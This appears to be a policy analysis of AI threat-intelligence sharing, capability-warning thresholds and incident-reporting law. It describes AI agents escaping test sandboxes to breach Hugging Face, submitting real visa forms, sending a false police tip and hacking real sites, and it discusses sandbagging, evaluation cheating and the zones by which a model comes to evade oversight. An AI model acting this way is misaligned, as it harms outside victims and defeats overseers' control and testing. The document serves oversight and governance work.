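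Misbehaviour by AI agents can often be partly fixed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says there is no patch to issue when a model uses access it should never have reached. This is true of the model's tendency to look for such access, which may appear in one run and not the next. But the access itself often comes from a password left in a file or an open network connection, which operators can remove. A useful warning would describe both the behaviour and the source of the access, since other operators can close the same gap immediately even if nobody knows how to change the behaviour.

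### The AI-ISAC and the groups that came first

In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, a centre for companies to share information about AI security threats across all infrastructure sectors. DHS, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director were to set it up. It would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a draft memo was circulating among agencies and there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. No launch had been made public by early December 2026.

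Andersen wanted to get the design right so that companies wouldn't feel they needed to form a separate group later. Two other initiatives have since appeared. One is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse launched by the White House in July 2026 and run by the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon. It collects reports of flaws that AI models find in ordinary software, removes duplicates and checks them. It passes them to the software's makers through the CERT Coordination Center's disclosure platform, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle doesn't cover flaws in the AI models themselves or their dangerous abilities. According to Federal News Network, industry associations say the administration considers the programme "fundamentally at risk" if the 2015 Act expires.

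In August, an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, for confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. Its draft principles would prevent any single company from controlling the findings. SAFE is closer than Gold Eagle to what an AI-ISAC would do, but it too was only a proposal at the time.

CISA already works with hospitals and power companies, so it would be the obvious body to connect them with an AI-ISAC. But the White House left CISA off its new AI task force, and experts in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. For now, a developer that finds a flaw in someone else's software can use Gold Eagle, and one that finds a jailbreak can use the Frontier Model Forum if it is a member. A hospital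 that finds an AI agent probing its network can call CISA or its own sector's centre, but neither has a settled way to pass the warning to every AI developer that may need it.

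## Setting a common standard for capability warning signs

A warning sign is an observation that suggests serious harm is becoming more likely, whether or not any harm has occurred. Developers have to agree in some detail on what counts as one before their reports, or lack of reports, can be compared. A warning about an attacker usually contains something concrete, such as a network address, but a warning about what a model can do is a judgement based on tests. Two developers with similar results can judge them differently, so that one tells the government its model has crossed a danger threshold and the other reports nothing.

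O'Brien, Ee and colleagues interviewed 66 experts for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), and many independently complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. When definitions are vague, a company that fears punishment for silence will report too much, while one that doubts whether the law protects a particular report will withhold it.

### What a warning has to state

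The table lists what developers need to agree on. The last column fills it in for the invented hacking report, with a threshold added.

| Element | What the developer states | Entry for the invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The harmful act and how much human help it needs | Breaking into a company network without human help |
| Test | The task, the tools allowed and what counts as success | One simulated network; the model must reach a protected file |
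| Threshold | The result, fixed in advance, that counts as a warning | Success in at least 5 of 20 attempts |
| Elicitation effort | Time, tools, extra training and number of attempts | Four days; testers split the task into steps; no extra training |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on, and how often a request got past them | Off for the main test; with them on, one phrasing worked in 3 of 50 tries |
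| Uncertainty | The plausible range, and any reasons for doubt | 6 of 20, so a true rate of roughly 12% to 54%; testers suspect it is higher than 30% |
| Start of the duty | The event that starts the clock | The fifth success, even if the report isn't finished |

Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out an ability the model already has. The testers' first method got only 1 success in 20, so a developer that stopped there could truthfully have said its model was below the threshold. A standard therefore needs to set a minimum level of elicitation effort as well as a threshold.

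The duty to report a dangerous capability should start when a tester first records a result above the threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, as Pistillo and Stix describe it, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria for "high impact capabilities", or of learning that it will. The Act's main trigger is the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can date fairly precisely. A dangerous capability has no such clear date, because testers may see it on a Monday, score it on Thursday and present it to a safety committee a month later. If the duty started with the committee's decision, the company could postpone the report by postponing the meeting. If the tester's first result proves wrong, the developer can send a correction.

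### Ten attempts instead of one

Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 20% of independent attempts. Its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so it has about an 89% chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts.

Developers share a warning threshold only if it specifies how many attempts the model gets. Suppose two developers test the same model and agree that it is dangerous if it "solves the task more than half the time". One allows a single attempt per trial and records a 20% success rate. The other allows ten attempts per trial, counts the trial as a success if any attempt succeeds, and records 89%. Only the second developer sends a warning.

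The more relevant figure depends on the threat. A hacker may be able to try ten times in an afternoon and will know at once which attempt worked, so the 89% better reflects the danger. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may need weeks for each attempt and may be unable to tell a good batch from a failed one, so the 20% is more realistic.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 20% is an average over 100 tasks, and the model always solves 20 of them and never solves the other 80, it will still solve only 20% with ten attempts at each. Developers should report results for each task, at least to whoever receives the warning.

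Short tests can also miss the ability entirely. About one in nine developers testing the model in the first example would see it fail all ten attempts. After ten failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes 59 failures in a row to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%.

### Standard forms for test results

Some of this information already has a reporting standard. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for describing dangerous-capability tests in the reports that developers release with their models. They consulted 23 experts from companies, governments, universities and civil society, and began with chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers who follow STREAM explain how a test relates to a specific threat, how it was built and scored, and how the testers drew out the model's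 ability. They also report the model's results, comparison results such as those of human experts, and their interpretation of the results. A three-page template makes the standard easier for companies to adopt.

The STREAM template would let an outsider see that one company allowed ten attempts and another allowed one. It doesn't set the number of attempts, and a developer could follow it fully while choosing a threshold that no model will reach for years. Model reports also usually appear at release, which is late for a warning. The template would be more useful if developers also filed it privately as soon as they had a worrying result.

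O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a private report include fields for the developer, the model, the sensitivity of the information, every dangerous-capability test with its results and scope, current and planned safeguards, and the computing power used in training. They would leave out the model's architecture, training data, and techniques for training and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), because thieves and competitors would want these details. But fine-tuning is one of the main ways to draw out a hidden ability, so a workable compromise is to state whether the testers fine-tuned the model and for how long, without saying how.

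### How developers' thresholds compare

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the safety policies of twelve developers, nine of which set capability thresholds. The table compares six of them on biological and chemical weapons. Several also cover nuclear and radiological weapons. No entry is later than December 2025, and Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026.

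| Developer | Whom the model helps | What they can then do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Not stated in the threshold |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | The same scenario without generative AI |
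| Microsoft | People with some scientific education | Develop and deliver a known threat | Not stated in the threshold |
| Amazon | People who aren't experts in the subject | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other public research and tools |
| xAI | Not stated | Get answers to at least 1 in 20 restricted questions | Not applicable |

In the last column, OpenAI's comparison stays fixed at 2021, while Amazon's moves because the public alternatives improve every year and may include other companies' models. A new model could therefore be considerably more helpful to a terrorist than last year's and still add little to what anyone can download. Meta goes further and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Comparing a model with current alternatives is a reasonable way to judge what one release adds, but a fixed comparison is better for warning signs because a government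 preparing its defences needs to know the total help available to an attacker.

xAI's figure measures something else. It shows how often the released system answers questions it should refuse, so a model could know how to make a weapon and still pass. It's a useful test of safeguards, but it doesn't reveal what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

The policies also differ on how much harm counts as catastrophic. California's Senate Bill 53 uses more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. xAI uses more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. O'Brien and colleagues foresaw the problem, noting that one reader might take a "high" danger to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000 or more.

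For AI systems that speed up AI research, OpenAI's highest threshold has two alternative indicators. One is an agent that does research better than any human scientist. The other is a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI correctly calls the second a lagging indicator. Nobody could verify it until the acceleration had lasted for months, so it could confirm an earlier warning but not replace one.

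A policy can miss the next capability to emerge, as happened with hacking. Anthropic's May 2025 policy set no formal threshold for hacking and listed it as an area for further study. By mid-2026, the company's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks for them, sometimes for under $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

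Few policies have numerical thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives 8 of the 12 developers 10% or less on this point, often because they use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. Its scores for elicitation range from 90% for OpenAI to zero for five companies. Seven developers score 10% or less on how often they test, while Naver, a South Korean company, promises a test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. The scores rate what companies have published, so a developer with good private practices could score badly, though other companies can't adopt practices they haven't seen.

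Newer versions have not solved the problem. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was still urging Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds quantitative or measurable.

A numerical threshold can also be too lenient. xAI accepts a model for release if it lies in fewer than half of cases on a benchmark that pressures models to lie. Companies also have a legal reason to stay vague, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published policy, and a precise threshold is easier to violate than "meaningful uplift". Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by setting a default threshold for any company that doesn't define one. The EU's code of practice partly addresses this by requiring measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

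### What they promise to tell governments

Even with identical thresholds, not all the companies would have to notify the government when a model crossed one. Anthropic's 2024 policy promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level, but didn't say how soon. Google DeepMind was then still exploring how to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies", and OpenAI's policy had no such mechanism, as Pistillo and Stix found. The 2025 promise quoted earlier, to "aim to share" information with authorities, applies only if a serious risk remains unmitigated. A developer that believed its safeguards were sufficient could therefore cross a capability threshold without telling the authorities. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a threshold.

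All three companies let CAISI test models under voluntary agreements, so officials may learn of a dangerous result anyway, but that depends on which models each company submits and when. A common standard should base the duty to notify on what the model can do with safeguards off, and let the developer describe its safeguards in the same notice so the recipient can decide whether they are good enough.

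### Precursors on the way to a red line

All of these thresholds are close to the danger. Pistillo and Stix want warnings to start earlier, with what they call precursory capabilities, which are simpler skills that a model must have before it can have a specified dangerous one. They adapt the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers draw event trees to trace how one failure leads to another. They give the example of a burglar who can't open a vault without locksmithing skills, and can't pick locks without steady hands.

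Their zoning taxonomy arranges the precursors of each dangerous ability in zones that lead towards a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In simplified form, its six zones run as follows:

1. The model can reason about itself and about the fact that others may oversee it.
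2. It can reason about exactly how they oversee it, and about having different goals from theirs.
3. It can work out that discovery would make it less likely to achieve its goals, and that it would need to evade or weaken the oversight.
4. It can pursue goals covertly, perform badly on purpose in tests (known as sandbagging) or pretend to share its developers' aims.
5. It can do these things under strong oversight.
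6. It can cheat on evaluations without anyone noticing.

A developer would tell a government testing body about each precursor when the developer's tests first found it, before releasing the model. The testing body would protect the information more strictly as the model moved through the zones, up to official classification if necessary. An ordinary confidential file might be enough in zone 1, but by zone 4 the developer might need staff with security clearance to discuss the result. The testing body would also alert its foreign counterparts if they could protect the information.

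The sixth zone is the best reason to start early. If a model can cheat on evaluations unnoticed, evaluations won't reveal that it can, so any useful warning has to come from an earlier zone.

But people wouldn't learn much from early reporting. Any recent model can reason about the fact that people oversee it, so every developer would have to report zone 1 every time. It would be better to cover the early zones in a routine periodic report and require immediate notice from zone 4 onwards, or whenever a model advances by two zones between tests.

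### When abilities arrive out of order

The taxonomy works best if every model passes through the zones in the same order. Parts of that order are close to logically necessary, since a model can't reason about undermining oversight if it doesn't know that oversight exists. Other parts describe only one possible route, since a model connected to specialist software may not need a skill that the software supplies. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge in a footnote that a full version should be a network of causal links.

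Even if the order is right, it may give little notice. A larger training run can carry a model through several zones before anyone tests it again. O'Brien and colleagues add that new abilities can emerge unexpectedly and go undetected for some time, and that people can get more out of an existing model with better tools or fine-tuning. In those cases, the warning would come no earlier than the danger.

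Developers haven't agreed on the precursors either. For models that could act and survive on their own, Pistillo and Stix list eight precursors from Anthropic's documents and seven from OpenAI's. Both lists include self-replication, gathering resources and resisting shutdown. Only Anthropic's includes deceiving people, and only OpenAI's includes self-improvement. Neither list is in causal order.

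A proposed order would be fairly easy to check against past models. Testers could run all the precursor tests on several dozen models and look for any that have a later skill without an earlier one. If they found many, and those models still lacked the earlier skill after better elicitation, the order would be wrong. Pistillo and Stix don't report such a test, so their taxonomy is still a hypothesis about how models develop.

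A standard can use the taxonomy without relying on that hypothesis. Finding a precursor would be a reason to look for the next skill, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence that the model is safe. Direct evidence of a dangerous ability would trigger a report regardless of earlier test results. The standard also needs a category for unlisted abilities, because *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that no developer commits to a process for identifying new kinds of risk.

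### Finders, a clearinghouse and defenders

A warning that meets the standard still has to reach people who can act on it. O'Brien and colleagues propose a reporting process based loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A finder, such as a developer, a hired evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher, reports a capability to a coordinator, which is a clearinghouse preferably inside the US government. The coordinator judges the report's importance and forwards it to defenders, including agencies responsible for a particular risk, other AI companies, and businesses such as makers of synthetic DNA.

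The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the ability becomes public. This works only if attackers don't know the ability exists or can't access a model that has it. If the danger comes from the model itself, the developer must also be able to control it.

Their cyber scenario begins when a developer, partway through training a model, finds that it has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure.

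1. The developer reports the finding to the coordinator, which passes it to CISA, the lead agency for cyber threats.
2. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council.
3. The developer tightens security around the model and limits its use.
4. Agencies and the developer use the model to find weaknesses across several sectors, and operators repair them.
5. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks. It achieves very little.

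The scenario is optimistic in giving defenders a year. They get that long only if no other developer is close behind, and operators must be able to install all those repairs. In a second scenario from the same report, about a tool for designing viruses, many more people could build an equivalent after only 6 to 12 months. Outside researchers discover that tool's ability through skilful elicitation, which is a good reason to accept reports from people other than the developer.

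The companies that gave selected partners early access to their strongest models in 2026 partly followed the cyber scenario, but without the clearinghouse at the centre of the plan.

| Part of the proposal | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finders | In place: developers' own teams, outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research, and CAISSI |
| Duty to report capabilities | Federal requirement cancelled; voluntary testing agreements remain |
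| Clearinghouse | Missing: Gold Eagle handles flaws in ordinary software, and the Frontier Model Forum's exchange serves its six members |
| Common standard for triage | None in general use |
| Defenders organised by type of risk | Partial: the TRAINS Taskforce brings other agencies into CAISSI's tests, but joining a test is not the same as leading the response |

CAISSI comes closest to being a clearinghouse, but it may not be independent enough for O'Brien and colleagues, who want a coordinator that no party can unduly influence. They also considered the export-control bureau, CISA and the Department of Energy. CISA has the best links to infrastructure operators but less expertise in AI.

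In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) argued that reporting abilities as well as incidents can prevent or limit the worst incidents. They suggested starting with a small "fire alarm" that reacts to large jumps in ability, and moving to continuous monitoring once there was firmer evidence of a threat to national security. The alarm alone could miss a dangerous ability that builds up through many small improvements. When they wrote, they saw no immediate concern that models could meaningfully help attackers. Mythos has changed that, at least for hacking, so by their own test continuous monitoring is now warranted.

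### False alarms and triage

O'Brien and colleagues expected their clearinghouse to receive 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from 5 to 10 companies. They proposed 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million. Whether that is enough depends largely on how many reports are false alarms.

Suppose 1,000 reports arrive in a year, and 20 of them describe an ability that needs a response. The staff correctly escalate 90% of those 20 and mistakenly escalate 10% of the other 980. Defenders receive 18 real warnings and 98 false alarms, so only about one escalated report in six is real. If two specialists need three weeks to investigate each escalated report, the investigations take about 700 person-weeks, roughly a year's work for 15 people.

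With the same error rates but only 100 reports, still including 20 real ones, defenders would receive 18 real warnings and 8 false alarms, so more than two in three would be real. Repeating the test independently also helps. With the same error rates, a second test would cut the 116 escalated reports in the first case to about 16 real warnings and 10 false alarms, but the two tests together would miss about 4 of the original 20 real ones.

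These rates are invented, but false alarms will outnumber real warnings whenever real ones are rare enough. Developers also make false alarms more likely by running many tests. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of 40 independent tests, there is an 87% chance that it fails at least one. Missing a real warning is usually much worse than investigating a false one, so simply raising the thresholds isn't a good solution. The clearinghouse can make the first check quick and cheap, and ask for a repeat test before a defender spends weeks on the warning.

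O'Brien and colleagues propose speeding up triage by marking reports from known developers and experts as high priority. The clearinghouse should do this cautiously, because at Babcock & Wilcox an engineer gave the right warning and the company didn't act on it. An anonymous report with full test logs may deserve more attention than a vague one from a large company.

They also advise against a single severity score from 1 to 10, and prefer a system that CISA already uses for software flaws. It sorts flaws by the response they need, such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act", based on factors including how easily an attacker could automate the attack and how it could affect the public. For AI, "Track" might mean repeating the test on the next model, "Attend" might mean asking an agency to check the result within days, and "Act" might mean alerting defenders and asking the developer to limit access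 immediately. A threat to hundreds of lives or more would go to the President and the National Security Council.

### Gaming, saturated tests and models that recognise them

Once a test result triggers a legal duty, developers have a reason to avoid that result. They could test before the last stage of training, when the model is weaker, or give the testers little time. They could also change the threshold. xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft policy but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. This doesn't prove why xAI removed the thresholds, but outsiders can't rule out the obvious explanation that it did so because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

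Policies at Anthropic and OpenAI have also let each company consider its competitors' practices when deciding whether its own safeguards are adequate. Whether or not that makes sense for safeguards, competitors' practices should not affect a company's duty to report. Otherwise each company could treat the others' dangerous models as a reason not to report its own.

A few rules would make gaming harder. Developers should register the test and threshold before they see the results, and publish a log of every later change with the reason for it. They should test the version they intend to use or release, and retest it after significant further training or when new tools become available. An outside evaluator should repeat a random sample of the tests, including some that the model passed comfortably.

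A test is saturated when the best models get almost everything right, so it can't distinguish between them or show how far beyond the threshold a model has gone. The Future of Life Institute notes that models have increasingly saturated capability benchmarks. A high score on an easy test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it removes the reassurance a low score would have given. A developer whose test has saturated should therefore report that the test can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, and should treat the model as above the threshold until a harder test shows otherwise.

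The hardest problem is that a model that recognises an evaluation could hide an ability it would use elsewhere. More testing of the same kind won't solve this. OpenAI's policy lists this behaviour, called sandbagging, as a subject for research but doesn't set a threshold for it. Google DeepMind gives an illustrative level at which the company could no longer rule out that a model was seriously undermining human control, even while monitoring its written reasoning.

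Testers can look for signs of this by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, comparing its results on obvious and disguised versions of the same task, and fine-tuning it briefly to see whether its score jumps by more than so little training should explain. None of these methods is conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The standard should treat a model's recognition that it is being tested as a warning sign and require developers to report how often they saw it. Test recognition should also affect how much weight other results get. A model that breaks into a simulated network has that ability whether or not it recognized the simulation. But if a model fails after writing that the network looks fake, the failure is very weak evidence that it lacks the ability, and the developer shouldn't use it to claim that the model is below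 the threshold.

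## Reporting incidents and near misses

An incident report describes something an AI system has already done, so it involves less guesswork than a warning about what a model might do. Lawmakers still have to decide how serious an event must be before a developer has to report it, and they have set different thresholds. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said the break-in didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

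### What the three laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents", which the law limits to four kinds of event:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
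2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely adopts California's definitions but gives developers much less time to report.

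The EU's AI Act has a broader trigger for reporting, the "serious incident", which can lead to harm directly or indirectly. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report these incidents without undue delay. The specific deadlines are in the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
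|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The four kinds of event above | Largely the same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
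| First deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident happened | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |
| Published | Anonymised, combined information once a year, from 2027 | An annual report by the office | No routine publication of individual reports |

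The Hugging Face case shows how much the California law depends on physical injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, so the third category doesn't apply. The second requires a catastrophe, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth comes closest, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but someone would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. The answer could well have been the same if the agents had broken into a hundred companies instead of one.

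The EU code fits the case better because it specifically mentions cyberattacks. The code's reporting deadline runs from when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a first report would have been due within five days of OpenAI tracing the attack to its agents. OpenAI's notification doesn't prove that the company thought it was legally required to report, since companies may also notify regulators to stay on good terms with them.

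The California law also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summary could mention a break-in that isn't reportable as an incident, but the developer decides whether the break-in bears on catastrophic risk.

### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance with a much lower threshold. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the guidance uses the term "SI control incident". According to the National Law Review, an event has to meet all of these conditions:

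- One or more AI agents took a significant action.
- The action was "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.
- It compromised a policy, control or security measure, whether the operator had spelled this out or only implied it.
- The operator had imposed that limit to define the agent's task or to keep humans in charge.

None of the conditions requires an injury or even an outside victim. The examples in the guidance include operating machinery in unauthorised ways, making unauthorised payments and contacting outsiders without permission.

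An event can be both an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, and a control incident, in which the AI system is the source. The Hugging Face break-in was clearly both. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes how AI agents escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown flaw in software that handled downloads. They reached Hugging Face's production systems, where the company later recovered a record of about 17,600 agent actions. The operation also involved four accounts at four other services.

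A less obvious case involves visa forms submitted by an Anthropic model. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), Anthropic gave the model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* cites a State Department official, through Axios and Anadolu Agency, as saying that Anthropic's testing produced 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised.

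Anthropic implied that the model should stay away from the real form by giving it a practice one, so the model crossed an implied limit. It is less clear that this was "significant". An operator who wanted to avoid a report could reasonably call one stray application a clerical accident, but twenty of them show that nothing in the test environment would have stopped the model from sending a more harmful form.

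The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police during testing is easier to classify. The guidance lists contacting an outsider without permission as an example, and a false lead can waste detectives' time or put suspicion on an innocent person. The tip was not a conventional hack, so a law limited to cybersecurity incidents would probably not cover it.

The definition works worst in a case from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Irregular told an OpenAI model that it had no internet access and gave it a fictional target to attack. But the test environment could reach the internet, and the target's name matched a real website. SC Media reports that the model exploited the real site, treating it as part of the exercise. The model arguably did what its operator asked. If so, the attack was instructed and falls outside the definition, even though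 a real organisation was hacked.

A similar gap exists when an attacker hides instructions in a web page that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The guidance treats the agent's resulting actions as instructed, so it excludes them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this exclusion a blind spot. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the issue, but the objection is fair because a hospital needs to know that its records have been copied, regardless of who or what gave the order.

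People trying to fix the agent need to know the cause, because better filters may stop an injected instruction but not a model's own tendency to look for ways around obstacles. A reporting rule can cover any unauthorised access to an outsider's system, whatever the cause, and require the developer to state in the report whether the operator, an adversary or neither directed the agent.

### Near misses and the three reporting practices

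The guidance also covers control near misses, in which an incident didn't happen but was imminent or could reasonably have been foreseen. If an agent finds a password for an outside service and tries to use it, but a network filter blocks the attempt, that is a near miss. On a broad reading, it would also be a near miss if testers discovered that a supposedly isolated environment had been connected to the internet for a month, even if no agent had used the connection.

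The last three of the guidance's ten practices concern reporting. Under Practice 8, the operator should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. The operator should also give their security teams the timelines and transcripts they need, and share lessons with model developers and the companies that provide tests and infrastructure. When Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs this summer, it found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

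Under practice 9, the operator first meets its legal duties to report, including any to CISA. It can then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a list of compromised machines gives little information about how the agent behaved.

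Practice 10 of the voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA calls for telling the public about incidents "as early as feasible" where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company could take that to mean a week or a year. The guidance is explicitly not legal advice, though the National Law Review expects insurers, courts and business partners to start using it as a benchmark.

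CAISSI may not be ready for incident and near-miss reports. It still had no permanent head in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and the head of its parent institute was also its acting director.

### Detection, notification and publication

After an incident, the developer may take time to notice it, more time to tell the victim or the authorities, and still more to tell the public. The table gives the known dates for 2026.

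| Case | Event | Developer found it | Victim knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | Early October | By 9 October |
| State Department | One application in May, 19 in August | By 9 October | By 9 October | By 9 October |

The first row follows OpenAI's own account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August. The victim publicly disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The full explanation took another 37 days. This case supports GovAI's recommendation for more reliable attribution, because the victim could see the attack but could not tell whose agents were behind it.

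TechRadar cites Anthropic's figure that the police tip went undetected for 72 days. The detection date this implies agrees with Hoefer's account that Anthropic found the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

If the tip had been a reportable incident, New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by 1 October, and California's 15-day limit would have required one by 13 October. Anthropic might have met both deadlines or missed the first by a few days, but either way the police would have had a false tip in their files for more than two months. Deadlines that start at discovery can't shorten the delay before discovery, which was the longest in this case, and they give companies a slight reason not to look too hard for incidents.

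A regulator could deal with this by requiring developers to search their test environment records at fixed intervals for connections to outside systems. A monthly search might have found the tip in August. Developers should also have to report both when an event happened and when they found it, so the regulator can see which companies are slow to notice.

The visa forms are harder to judge. More than four months passed between the first application in May and disclosure in October, but without the date on which Anthropic found the applications, nobody can tell how much of the delay was slow detection and how much was slow notification. Nineteen of the 20 applications came in August, after Anthropic had disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations. The review behind that disclosure had covered cybersecurity tests, so the company may not have been checking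 tasks such as filling in government forms.

Other developers have been slow too. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government health portal, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, according to TechRadar. Many organisations delete their security logs after 90 days. An Australian agency with that policy would have had only six days after the notification to save its records of the day of the breach, and the companies Gemini breached might already have lost theirs. Developers should therefore notify victims as soon as they identify them, even if they don't yet know the cause.

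### Should near misses be compulsory?

The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels so that they don't bury serious signals. In its May 2026 brief, it also warns that if definitions are vague, each company will interpret them differently and nobody will be able to compare the results. The Forum wants regulators to tie reports to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, and to write the definitions with the companies that will have to report.

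GovAI would make near misses reportable and explicitly include incidents during training, testing and internal use. Its strongest evidence is that the public learned of this summer's events through independent researchers, government testers, hacked companies and developers that chose to disclose them, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* adds that disclosure often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found the incident.

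The Forum wrote its brief two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so it could not have considered these cases, which weaken its argument considerably. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents since July, and all four had belonged to the Forum's voluntary sharing agreement for more than a year. The agreement may have helped them share information privately, but it didn't get the news to Australia or the Philadelphia police any sooner.

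GovAI has the better case on internal use. Every incident discussed here happened in a test, so a law that covered only released products would not have applied to any of them. Developers also tend to run their newest models internally first, sometimes with the safeguards off.

Whether a small office could handle reports of near misses depends on how many there are. TechRadar counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and its author's own tally of documented cases exceeds 80. If both figures cover those four months, the annual rate is roughly 90 to 240. O'Brien and colleagues planned a clearinghouse of 15 staff for up to 1,000 capability warnings a year, so a small office could handle this number.

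But these are events that companies noticed and chose to reveal, and about half of them reached an outside party. True near misses are probably far more common. A single wrong network setting could create a foreseeable risk in each of thousands of test runs. If a developer had to report each run, the Forum's concern about noise would be justified.

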